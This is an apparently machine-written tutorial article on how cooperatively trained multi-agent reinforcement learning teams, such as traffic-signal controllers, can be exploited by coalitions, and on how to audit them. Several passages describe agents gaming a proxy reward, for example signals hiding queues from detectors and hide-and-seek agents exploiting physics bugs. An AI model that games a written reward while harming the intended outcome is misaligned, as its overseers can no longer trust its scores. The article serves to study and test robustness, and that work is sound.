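# Robustness of cooperatively trained multi-agent policies to coalitions that exploit shared reward

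## Teams of learning agents and the shared reward

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to work as a team. Researchers have applied it to traffic lights, warehouse robots, power systems and video games. In the standard version, every agent receives the same numerical score after each step, called the shared reward, and training adjusts all of them to raise it. Each agent therefore learns its part while the others are learning to help. The team's robustness depends on what happens when some members later stop helping, especially when several stop together and coordinate what they do instead.

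Traffic signals make a good running example. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated a five-by-five grid of intersections with one agent at each. Every five seconds, each agent picks one of five phases, which are fixed combinations of red and green lights, such as green for cars going straight east and west and red for everyone else. If the phase changes, two seconds of yellow come first. The researchers trained the agents for a million of these five-second steps, or about 1,400 hours of simulated traffic.

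The alternative, a single program running the whole grid, would have to collect every traffic measurement in the network and then choose among $5^{25}$ combinations of phases, roughly $3 \times 10^{17}$, every five seconds. Chu and colleagues rule this out as infeasible. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) adds the practical concern that the whole network would depend on one central unit that must keep working.

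### Observations, policies and returns

An agent's observation is the information it receives before it acts. For each incoming lane, a signal in the grid receives the waiting time of the first car and the number of cars approaching within 50 metres. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights.

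After each action comes a reward. For signal $i$ at step $t$, Chu and colleagues used

$$r_{t,i} = -\sum_{l} \left(\text{queue}[l] + a \cdot \text{wait}[l]\right),$$

where the sum runs over the incoming lanes $l$, the measurements come five seconds after the decision, and $a$ sets how much waiting time counts against queue length. On the grid $a$ was 0.2. A signal with four cars queued in one lane, the first of which has waited 10 seconds, and no cars elsewhere gets $-(4 + 0.2 \times 10) = -6$. The reward is never positive, so the best a signal can do is bring it close to zero.

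Training aims to maximize the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Chu and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a queue that forms 100 decisions (a little over eight minutes) from now counts about 37 percent as much as the same queue now.

Even this simple reward is a compromise. *SocialLight* (Goel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the real objective in traffic control is to shorten everyone's trips, but that total travel time is hard to optimise directly because each trip collects delays at many junctions. The paper uses queue length instead. A reward that differs from what the designer wants is called a proxy reward, and almost every reward in traffic control is one.

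### The decentralised decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, set out the model and analysed how hard it is to solve. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from nine items:

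$$\left(I,\; S,\; (A_1, \ldots, A_n),\; T,\; R,\; (\Omega_1, \ldots, \Omega_n),\; O,\; \mathcal{H},\; \gamma\right)$$

- $I$ is the set of agents, numbered from 1 to $n$, here the 25 signals.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state is the full condition of the network, down to the position of every car, and no single agent sees it. The first state comes from a starting distribution $b_0$.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, here five phases. One action from each agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
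- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ takes the network from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward for taking joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ might receive.
- $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends, here 720.
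- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Each signal in a Dec-POMDP has its own actions and observations, but all signals share one reward function, so $R$ has no subscript. This shared reward makes the model cooperative. With a separate $R_i$ for each agent, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, in which agents' interests can conflict. Traffic researchers use the term "Dec-POMDP" more loosely. Goel and colleagues, for instance, describe traffic control as a Dec-POMDP but allow each junction a private reward.

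Because an agent sees so little at any one moment, it usually helps to remember. Agent $i$'s history $h_i$ is the record of its own past actions and observations, and its policy $\pi_i$ maps that history to an action or to a probability for each action. The 25 policies together form the joint policy $\pi$, whose value is the return the team can expect from the start:

$$V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

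Finding the best joint policy, the one with the highest value, is infeasible for all but tiny problems because a policy must specify an action for every history the agent might encounter. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent acting for three steps has seven possible observation histories and so $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. At five steps it has 31 histories and about two billion policies, and the number of joint policies for two such agents is the square of that. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with two agents, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Learning methods aim for a good joint policy instead. According to Amato, no known learning algorithm guarantees the best one when agents see only part of the state.

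### One reward for everyone, and who earned it

Designers share a reward because an agent with a local reward can improve its own result while making the team's worse. A traffic signal rewarded only for shortening its own queue will clear it as fast as possible and push the cars onto the next junction. Chu and colleagues saw something like this in a second simulation, built from 30 signalised intersections in Monaco. A greedy rule, which always gave green to the phase with the most approaching traffic, cut queues after the peak but did not keep delays down. They suspected that the central area had jammed because intersections upstream were maximising their own flow. A shared reward removes this incentive, since a jam two blocks away lowers the reward of the signal that caused it as much as that of the signal where it forms. It also simplifies the design, because a team with one reward needs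 only one network to estimate future returns, as Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad note.

Sharing one reward creates the credit-assignment problem. A single number for 25 signals doesn't show which of them contributed to it. If 24 signals improve and one gets worse, the total rises, and training reinforces the bad choice along with the good ones. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad write that, as a result, some agents become "lazy" because they receive the reward whether or not they contribute, and agents that are still exploring badly lower the score of agents that have already found good policies.

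One remedy is to ask what the team would have earned otherwise. A difference reward pays each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, a method that Amato describes, makes a similar comparison from a learned estimate. Let $\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ be the return the team can expect after joint history $\mathbf{h}$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and let $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ be everyone's action except agent $i$'s. Agent $i$'s credit is then

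$$C_i = \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{h}, b, \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

The second term averages the team's expected return over every action $b$ agent $i$ could have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. Suppose a signal chooses between two phases with equal probability, and the team's expected return is $-50$ with the first and $-70$ with the second. The average is $-60$, so the first phase receives a credit of $+10$ and the second $-10$, regardless of what the other 24 signals contributed to the total.

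### Training together, acting apart

Most current methods follow a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents train in a simulator, where the algorithm can use the histories and actions of all the agents and even the true state. At deployment, each agent acts only on its own history. For example, in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning on Traffic Signal Control* (Chao, Hsieh and Wang, 2022), a global agent that observes all the intersections guides the local signal agents during training and is not used afterwards.

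Many teams also use parameter sharing, in which all the agents run copies of one network and each agent's experience updates it. The copies can still act differently because each receives a different history, and designers can add an identifying number to each agent's input to let agents specialise. Amato reports that the approach is simple, scales well and often performs well.

QMIX gives each agent a function that scores its own actions, then feeds the scores of the chosen actions into a mixing network that estimates the value of the joint action. The mixing network's weights cannot be negative, so a higher score for one agent never lowers the team's estimate, and each agent can pick its top-scoring action without consulting the rest. The method can fail when an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same time.

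MAPPO extends proximal policy optimisation, a widely used single-agent method, to teams. During training, a central critic uses all the agents' histories to estimate whether a joint action turned out better or worse than expected. Each agent's policy then makes its own action more likely if the result was better, or less likely if it was worse. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy.

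MA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic) is Chu and colleagues' method for controlling traffic signals. Each signal trains its own policy and critic, and receives as extra input the observations of adjacent signals and the action probabilities their policies produced one step earlier. The method also replaces the single network-wide reward with one that gives less weight to distant signals.

Chu and colleagues' comparisons give some idea of how much these additions matter. On the grid, MA2C averaged a reward of $-414$, against $-845$ for a plainer version in which every signal trained on the network-wide reward, and $-972$ for the greedy rule. In the Monaco simulation, trip delay was 114 seconds for MA2C, 144 for the greedy rule and 165 for the plainer version. A shared reward on its own, then, did not reliably beat no cooperation. Because MA2C changes both the reward and the inputs, we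 can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the reward. Chu and colleagues also urge extensive effort and caution before anyone installs such a controller on real streets.

### The neighbour-weighted reward

MA2C's reward belongs to a family that sits between a purely local reward and a fully shared one. The simplest member comes from Wang, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agent $k$ trains on

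$$\hat{r}_k = r_k + \alpha \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}(k)} r_i,$$

where $r_k$ is its own reward, $\mathcal{N}(k)$ is the set of its neighbours, and the weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Take a signal whose own reward is $-4$, with two neighbours at $-2$ and $-6$ and a weight of 0.5. Its neighbour-weighted reward is

$$-4 + 0.5 \times (-2 - 6) = -8.$$

With a weight of 0, the signal trains only on its own reward, $-4$. With a weight of 1, it trains on the sum of all three rewards, $-12$. Wang and colleagues keep the weight strictly between 0 and 1. If the neighbourhood covers the whole network, as it does in their simpler simulations, a weight of 1 brings back the single shared reward and its credit-assignment problem.

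Chu and colleagues apply the weight once for every step of distance. If $d(i,j)$ is the smallest number of road links between signals $i$ and $j$, signal $i$ trains on

$$\tilde{r}_{t,i} = \sum_{j} \alpha^{d(i,j)}\, r_{t,j}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.75. The reward of an adjacent signal therefore has a weight of 75 percent, that of a signal two blocks away 56 percent, and that of a signal in the opposite corner of the grid, eight blocks away, about 10 percent. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) adopts the same weighting instead of one global reward, in a system that routes emergency vehicles and sets the signals along their way.

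Wang and colleagues object that the right discount for MA2C may be hard to find, although their own formula also needs a weight. Goel and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that a reward summed over neighbours depends on several agents' actions at once, so it varies more from step to step and an agent again struggles to tell what its own action contributed. They propose a smaller version of COMA, with a critic that takes in only a junction and its direct neighbours and calculates the junction's share of the neighbourhood's reward. The choice of weight may also affect robustness, since it determines how much of an agent's training signal depends on its neighbours' behaviour.

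### What training takes for granted

All of these methods fit an agent's policy to the teammates it trained with. The dependence is easiest to see in independent Q-learning, a basic method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Amato writes out what such an agent in fact learns:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{h}} \hat{P}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{h} \mid h_i, a_i) \left[ r + \gamma \sum_{o_i} \hat{P}(o_i \mid \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i, a'_i) \right].$$

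The expression in brackets is the usual sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. The term in front of it, $\hat{P}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{h} \mid h_i, a_i)$, is how often each combination of teammates' actions and histories occurred during training when agent $i$ had history $h_i$ and took action $a_i$, so the value depends on how the teammates behaved during training.

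Suppose a traffic signal can either hold a line of cars or release them towards the next junction. During training, the next signal turned green for the cars nine times in ten. Releasing them gives the team a reward of $-10$ if the next signal is green and $-40$ if it is red, an average of $0.9 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times (-40) = -13$. Holding them gives $-20$, so the signal learns to release them. If the next signal later stays red, releasing the cars gives $-40$ and holding them would be better, but the trained policy still releases them.

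Centralised training does not remove the dependence, because the central critic estimates the value of the team's current policies and is not used after training. MA2C comes closest to an exception because each signal keeps receiving its neighbours' latest action probabilities, but the weights that turn this input into a phase come from training beside cooperative neighbours. The agents also do not normally adapt once deployed. Chao and colleagues criticise existing signal controllers for not retraining once they are running.

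All this training relies on teammates behaving at deployment as they did in training. A broken sensor or a software update at one junction could change that behaviour by accident, while a coalition changes it in a coordinated way. A coalition is a subset of the agents that choose or learn their behaviour together, for a goal the rest of the team does not have, while the remaining agents keep following their trained policies. For example, three signals along one avenue might time their lights to keep that avenue clear at the expense of every street that crosses it. Two quantities measure the damage: the coalition gain, which is how much the members improve their own objective, and the team loss, which is how far the team's return falls. Amato's introduction does not cover self-interested agents or the problem of coordinating with unfamiliar partners, and the training methods it covers have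 no step that prepares an agent for either.

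## When a coalition can gain against a team trained on one reward

Suppose training has succeeded completely, so that the joint policy $\pi$ earns the highest return any joint policy can. A coalition whose only goal is that same shared reward then has nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. Write $\pi'_C$ for any new policies the members of a coalition $C$ might adopt, $\pi_{-C}$ for the policies of the remaining agents, and $V(\pi)$ for the team's expected return. The proof takes two lines:

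1. The new combination $(\pi'_C, \pi_{-C})$ is itself a joint policy of the team.
2. Since $\pi$ maximises $V$ over all joint policies, $V(\pi'_C, \pi_{-C}) \le V(\pi)$.

The result holds for coalitions of every size, up to the whole team. Members may agree on a plan in advance, but each must still act on its own history, as in training. If three traffic signals began exchanging detector readings after deployment, their policies would fall outside the set over which the return was maximised, and they might push the return above the old maximum. A shared random number could not do this, because the return from a randomised plan is an average over fixed plans, none of which exceeds $V(\pi)$.

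### Four ways the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the coalition cares about the shared reward. A self-interested coalition pursues its own benefit and harms the team only as a side effect. Self-interest is common in the systems engineers want to automate. Fele, Debada and colleagues (2021) point out in *Coalitional control for self-organizing agents* that independent parties often co-own public infrastructure, and that running it requires trade-offs between sectors that compete directly.

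*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, describes a simulation in which private and shared interests can diverge widely. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. In one version, a night with $x$ visitors adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the shared reward, so a night adds the most when six agents visit. The team therefore does best when six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 go on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2. Suppose instead that each agent cares only about an equal share of its own night's reward. The 132 get almost nothing. If 60 of them move to the six quiet nights, ten to each, their shares rise to about 0.07 each, or 4.2 altogether, but the team's total falls by about half, to 6.7.

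The guarantee offers no protection against a hostile coalition, which aims to lower the team's return. Suppose an intruder controls three traffic signals and wants to cause a jam. The team's return starts at its maximum, so any change in the signals' behaviour either lowers it or leaves it the same. The intruder may also be able to produce histories that never occur under $\pi$. Maximising the return does not constrain what the remaining agents do in those histories, so their actions there may be very bad.

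The guarantee also requires $\pi$ to be the true maximum, which learning rarely finds. Under a shared reward, an agent that raises its own reward by changing its behaviour also raises the team's. Wolpert and colleagues note that this property covers one agent or group changing at a time. When every agent does as well as it can given the others' behaviour, the team has reached only a critical point of its return, which may be well below the maximum. For example, two signals might both run a 60-second cycle and earn $-30$. They would earn $-20$ if both switched to 90 seconds, but $-50$ if only one did. Neither signal has a reason to change alone, although the pair would gain by changing together.

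In the bar simulation, averaged over 50 runs, agents trained on the shared reward ended with lower performance than agents trained on a difference reward, which converged to the optimum. A coalition that found the missing improvement would help the whole team, provided the shared reward measured the right thing.

That proviso fails when the team trains on a proxy reward. The inequality still holds for the proxy, but it doesn't apply to the outcome the designer wanted. A coalition can then raise the proxy reward while making the outcome worse, even if its members have no private interest or ill will.

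### Coalition gain and team loss

To measure exploitation, let $J_C(\pi)$ be the coalition's own return, calculated like the team's but from whatever its members value. The coalition gain is the most that $C$ can add to this return while the remaining agents keep their policies:

$$G_C = \max_{\pi'_C} J_C(\pi'_C, \pi_{-C}) - J_C(\pi).$$

The gain is never negative, because the coalition can always keep its trained policy. The team loss depends on the policy the coalition actually adopts:

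$$L_C(\pi'_C) = V(\pi) - V(\pi'_C, \pi_{-C}).$$

For a hostile coalition, $J_C = -V$, so the coalition gain equals the team loss from its best attack. For a coalition that values the shared reward, $J_C = V$, so any coalition gain is also a gain for the team, or a negative team loss. For a self-interested coalition, coalition gain and team loss have no fixed relation, so a test should report both.

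Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which a group of agents is bargaining. If all stay at the table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition profits from leaving, but with ten agents, a single departure cuts the total from 20 to 1. A test that checks only for profitable deviations would miss the damage a single faulty agent could do.

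A coalition can also gain without any loss to the team. Suppose the three signals that favour their own avenue cut delay there by ten vehicle-minutes and add ten on the cross streets. Total delay is unchanged, so the team loss is zero, but drivers on the cross streets are worse off. It therefore helps to report returns for individual agents as well.

Nobody can compute the maximum in $G_C$ exactly for a realistic network, so testers estimate it by training a coalition against the frozen team. The gain that coalition achieves is a lower bound on the true gain.

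### A game that only a pair can exploit

Consider three agents that each either cooperate or defect once. Their payoffs depend on how many defect:

| Agents defecting | Each defector gets | Each cooperator gets | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |

A designer who trains on the total payoff wants all three agents to cooperate, since that gives the maximum total of 12. Suppose training succeeds, but some agents later begin to pursue their own payoffs. An agent that defects alone gets 3 instead of 4, so a test that changes one agent at a time finds no gain.

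Two agents that defect together get 5 each instead of 4. The coalition gain is $10 - 8 = 2$, the team loss is $12 - 10 = 2$, and the remaining agent's payoff falls from 4 to 0. The pair is also stable, because if one member went back to cooperating, only one defector would remain and the returning member would get 4 instead of 5.

The pair's gain depends on the third agent's policy staying fixed. If the third agent could retrain, it would also defect and get 2 instead of 0. Everyone would then get 2, leaving the pair worse off than before it defected. Deployed agents whose policies never update can't respond this way.

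The damage can be far larger relative to the gain. In another of Halpern's games, $n$ players each choose 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. With 100 players, a pair that switches together gains 2 in total while the team's total falls from 100 to 4.

### Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

All three agents cooperating is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player can gain by deviating. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) restates a stricter condition that Aumann proposed in 1959. A strong equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no coalition can deviate so that all its members earn more while the remaining players play as before. Cooperation in the three-agent game fails this condition because the pair can deviate together and both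 earn more. All three defecting also fails, since the three could switch together and get 4 each, and no other set of strategies in the game is a strong equilibrium.

Aumann was mainly interested in games that players repeat forever, where each player's payoff is the long-run average. In these games a strategy can include a response to betrayal, so players who keep "playing as before" may still change their actions. Aumann calls an outcome acceptable if, for every coalition, the players outside it can prevent its members from all getting more. He proved that the payoffs of acceptable outcomes in the single game are exactly the payoffs of strong equilibria in the endlessly repeated one.

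Cooperation in the three-agent game is acceptable. If a pair defects, the third agent can defect in reply. The pair then gets 2 each if both keep defecting, 4 each if both return to cooperating, and 5 and 0 if only one returns. No mixture of these gives both more than 4. A single agent can't get more than 4 while the others cooperate, and all three can't get more than 4 each because the total never exceeds 12. The threat of a reply could therefore sustain cooperation over many rounds, but a team trained only among cooperators has had no occasion to learn to reply this way.

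A well-known difficulty with strong equilibrium is that it can reject an outcome because of a deviation that would itself collapse. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both defect get 0 each, and would get 1 each if both cooperated, so mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium. But an agreement to cooperate would not last, because either player could then defect and get 2.

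*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) addresses the case in which players can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. Any agreement must then be self-enforcing. To be self-enforcing, it must be a Nash equilibrium, but that is not sufficient, because a coalition may still find a plausible deviation that benefits its members.

An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits every member. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits everyone in that group.

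Cooperation in the three-agent game also fails this weaker test, because the pair's joint defection is self-enforcing. Defection by all three agents passes the test. Two agents could return to cooperating and get 4 each, but either would then defect again to get 5. If all three returned to cooperating, a pair would defect as before. Coalition-proofness thus selects the outcome with the lowest total in the table, 6, so a designer still has to check whether an agreement that would last is also a good one.

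Some coalitions gain just by coordinating. In a game from Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. If all three choose at random, they match a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If players 1 and 2 both choose heads while player 3 still chooses at random, all three match half the time and the pair breaks even on average. Player 3 could respond by always choosing tails, but if the pair uses a shared coin toss to pick heads or tails, player 3 has no pattern to exploit. Two agents that run on the same random seed could coordinate this way.

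How much the risk of betrayal among members restrains a coalition depends on who controls it. Drivers who collude by agreement may cheat one another, so coalition-proofness is a sensible test for them. A company that runs a whole fleet, or an intruder who has taken over several signals, doesn't need the members to trust each other, so the coalition's total return $J_C$ matters more than whether every member benefits.

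### Coalitions and faulty agents together

In 2006, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, set a standard that allows for this kind of central control. With $u_i(\pi)$ as agent $i$'s own return, a joint policy is $k$-resilient if

$$u_i(\pi) \ge u_i(\pi'_C, \pi_{-C})$$

for every coalition $C$ of at most $k$ agents, every policy $\pi'_C$ and every member $i$ of $C$. A strong equilibrium rules out deviations that benefit all the members. Resilience also rules out those that benefit only one, since that one may have hijacked the others, threatened them or promised to pay them. A 1-resilient policy is just a Nash equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which no member can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, and this is closer to what anyone could hope to show for a learned policy.

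Resilience protects against agents that respond to incentives in the expected way. Others may have broken hardware or unusual tastes. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, while the top 1 percent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, apparently with nothing to gain. To cover surprises of this kind, Abraham and colleagues call a joint policy $t$-immune if, whatever up to $t$ agents do, no agent outside that group ends up worse off:

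$$u_i(\pi'_T, \pi_{-T}) \ge u_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every } i \notin T.$$

Here $T$ is any group of at most $t$ agents. Halpern's bargaining agents are $k$-resilient for every $k$ but not 1-immune, because if one agent leaves, all the others get nothing.

A $(k,t)$-robust policy combines the two kinds of protection, but the published definitions differ in a way that matters. Halpern calls a policy $(k,t)$-robust if it is both $k$-resilient and $t$-immune, which tests the coalition and the faulty agents separately. The formal definition in Abraham and colleagues lets them act at the same time. For separate groups $C$ and $T$, any policies $\pi'_C$ and $\pi'_T$ and every member $i$ of $C$, it requires

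$$u_i(\pi'_T, \pi_{-T}) \ge u_i(\pi'_C, \pi'_T, \pi_{-(C \cup T)}).$$

In words, following the trained policy must remain the coalition's best choice even while the faulty agents misbehave.

The two definitions give different results in the three-agent game. Cooperation is 1-resilient, because a lone defector loses, and 1-immune, because the other two agents still get 4 each. It is therefore (1,1)-robust in Halpern's sense. But if a fault makes agent 3 defect, agent 1 gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperation fails the simultaneous test. Testing faults and coalitions one at a time would miss this incentive to defect. The simultaneous inequality covers only the coalition's members, so a tester still has to check separately what happens to everyone else.

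These standards are demanding, and Halpern notes that outside the ordinary Nash case, $(k,t) = (1,0)$, a robust equilibrium may not exist. One can exist in some games if the players have a mediator, a trusted third party that collects their messages and tells each what to do. When $n > 3(k+t)$, the players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves, without knowing one another's payoffs. With 25 agents, the bound allows up to eight coalition members and faulty agents in total. The result only shows that players can reproduce a robust plan that already exists with a mediator. It doesn't show that the policies 25 traffic signals have learned by trial and error are robust.

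### When the written reward is wrong

The definitions so far take the returns as given. If the shared reward is a proxy, a coalition can raise the score while working against the designer's aim, and the recorded team loss will then have the wrong sign.

Two adjacent traffic signals, A and B, are joined by a short road without detectors. The team's reward is minus the number of queued vehicles that the detectors count. Initially, 20 vehicles are waiting at A, where the detectors count them, so the reward is $-20$. Signal A can release them onto the short road, and B can hold them there with a red light.

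| Signal A | Signal B | Counted queue | Hidden queue | Real queue | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as trained | as trained | 20 | 0 | 20 | $-20$ |
| releases the cars | as trained | 20 | 0 | 20 | $-20$ |
| as trained | holds red | 20 | 0 | 20 | $-20$ |
| releases the cars | holds red | 4 | 20 | 24 | $-4$ |

If A acts alone, B lets the cars through and they queue again at the next set of detectors. If B acts alone, the cars never reach the short road. When both act, the detectors count none of the 20 vehicles, but the hidden queue spills back across A's junction and blocks four cars on a side street, where a detector counts them.

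By the written reward, the coalition gain is 16 and the team loss is $-16$, so an operator who watched only the reward would conclude that the signals had improved. Measured in vehicles actually waiting, however, the team loss is 4.

The trained policy in this example earned $-20$ when $-4$ was available, so it had not maximised the written reward. Neither signal could discover the trick alone, because the score stayed at $-20$ if only one of them changed its behaviour. A training method that was better at finding joint improvements would be more likely to discover it. Stronger optimisation thus brings a team closer to the guarantee for the written reward, and may take it further from what the designer intended. A detector on the short road would remove this gap, but real proxies have gaps that are harder to spot, as a misspecified reward in simulated highway merging has shown.

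*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes trained teams exploiting a related kind of flaw. Two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received $+1$ when all of them were out of sight and $-1$ when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite, so each team had a common reward. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then locked the ramps out of reach.

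The seekers responded by exploiting an error in the simulator's physics. An agent standing on a box could grip it and still push itself along, so the box slid forward with the agent on top. Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode it to the shelter and got in. The hiders exploited the simulator's handling of contact to force ramps out of the play area.

The experiment shows that agents trained on a common reward can find and use faults their designers overlooked. It doesn't show a coalition turning on its own teammates, because whole teams were learning against open opponents. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box in place before building their shelter, which stopped the seekers from riding the boxes even though the physics error remained.

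## How to test a trained team against coalitions

A best-response audit estimates coalition gain by using a learning algorithm to search for the coalition's best policy. Testers freeze the trained team's policies, give a new learner with its own objective control of some of the agents, and measure how much the coalition gains and the team loses. Because the remaining agents no longer learn, they are effectively part of the coalition's environment, so testers can use standard reinforcement learning.

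### The audit step by step

Freezing the team means switching off learning while leaving everything else as it would run on the street. A policy that picks phases at random with certain probabilities should keep doing so. MA2C signals receive their neighbours' action probabilities at every step, so the tester must also decide whether coalition members can send false ones. An audit in which members report honestly does not cover coalitions that lie.

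Next, the testers choose the coalition and write down its objective. A hostile coalition's objective may be the negative of the team's return, while a self-interested coalition may want less delay on one avenue. The testers must state the team's own objective just as explicitly, and *Colosseum* (2026) also requires this in audits of language-model agents. The testers also decide what the members can see. If members exchange detector readings while they act, the result applies only to coalitions that can share readings this way.

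The coalition then trains with a stated budget. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on training teams of thousands of agents from recorded data, gives an example with a single deviating agent. Three attackers each try to exploit a population that shares one policy. Two learn by policy gradients, and the third looks one step ahead using an estimate of future returns. Each has a budget of 50,000 simulated runs. The paper reports the strongest attacker's result, averaged over 1,000 evaluation episodes.

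The last step compares the team with and without the coalition on the same random seeds, so that both versions face the same arriving cars. Testers need many evaluation seeds, which vary the traffic, and many training seeds, which vary the outcome of the attacker's training. If three training runs produce gains of 2, 3 and 40, the average of 15 understates the danger, because a real coalition could adopt the third policy. But the highest of several noisy results tends to be inflated by luck, so testers should rerun the third policy on new traffic before reporting a gain of 40.

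### Why the result is only a lower bound

Exploitability is how much an ideal opponent could gain against a fixed policy, and a trained attacker may gain less. Apart from sampling error, a large measured gain shows a real weakness, but a small one may only mean that the attacker learned badly. The same is true of the team loss that a hostile coalition causes. If the coalition is self-interested, the measured team loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss an ideal coalition would cause, because a more skilful coalition might gain more while doing less harm.

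In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues tested a learned attacker on three simple poker strategies whose exact exploitability they could calculate. It recovered 100 percent of the possible gain against a player who always folds and 99 percent against one who plays at random, but only 69 percent against one who always calls. Local best response, an older attack designed for poker, recovered 99.7, 65 and 99 percent respectively. Using the better attack against each player would have recovered about 99 percent or more every time, which is a good reason to test with more than one kind of attacker.

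An attacker can also fail completely. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of a program but not versions with more training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won against those versions and so had no successes to learn from. A better attacker could probably have done better, since the program could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. A coalition of signals has the same difficulty if its members must get a whole sequence of phases right before any delay changes. Starting the attackers from the team's trained policies instead of random weights may help.

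In Go, the attacker beat a strong program by steering games into endings that the program scored wrongly. The more the program searched before each move, the longer the attacker took to find this exploit. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest treating the amount of training an attacker needs as a separate measure of strength. Testers can plot coalition gain against training steps. If the curve is still rising when training stops, the true gain is probably larger than the measured gain.

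*DeepStack* (2017) reports that an attack called local best response lost to the DeepStack poker program despite having access to the program's action probabilities. According to the paper, the attack may not look far enough ahead, or the program may be much harder to exploit than its rivals. Similarly, when an audit of a trained team finds no gain for a coalition, the attack may be too weak or the team may be hard to exploit. To help tell which, testers can plant a known weakness in a copy of the team and check whether the attacker finds it.

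### Choosing the coalition

The Monaco simulation has 30 signals, each an agent, so there are 4,060 possible coalitions of three and 142,506 of five. If training one attacker took an hour, covering every coalition of three would take more than five months, and every coalition of five about 16 years. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that choosing the most damaging group is NP-hard in their model, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Testers therefore have to search for damaging coalitions and may miss the worst one.

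Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search with differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate answers by recombining them. Their framework, RTCA, looks for "critical agents", those whose actions affect the team most at a given moment. At every time step it works as follows:

1. Generate 400 random candidates. For an attack on two agents, each candidate lists two agents and a harmful action for each.
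2. For each candidate, pick three others and add half the difference between two of them to the third. If their first entries are agents 4, 9 and 5, the new entry is $4 + 0.5 \times (9 - 5) = 6$.
3. Mix entries from the new candidate and the old one at random.
4. Estimate the team's return under the old and new versions, and keep the one with the lower estimate.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then use the most harmful candidate.

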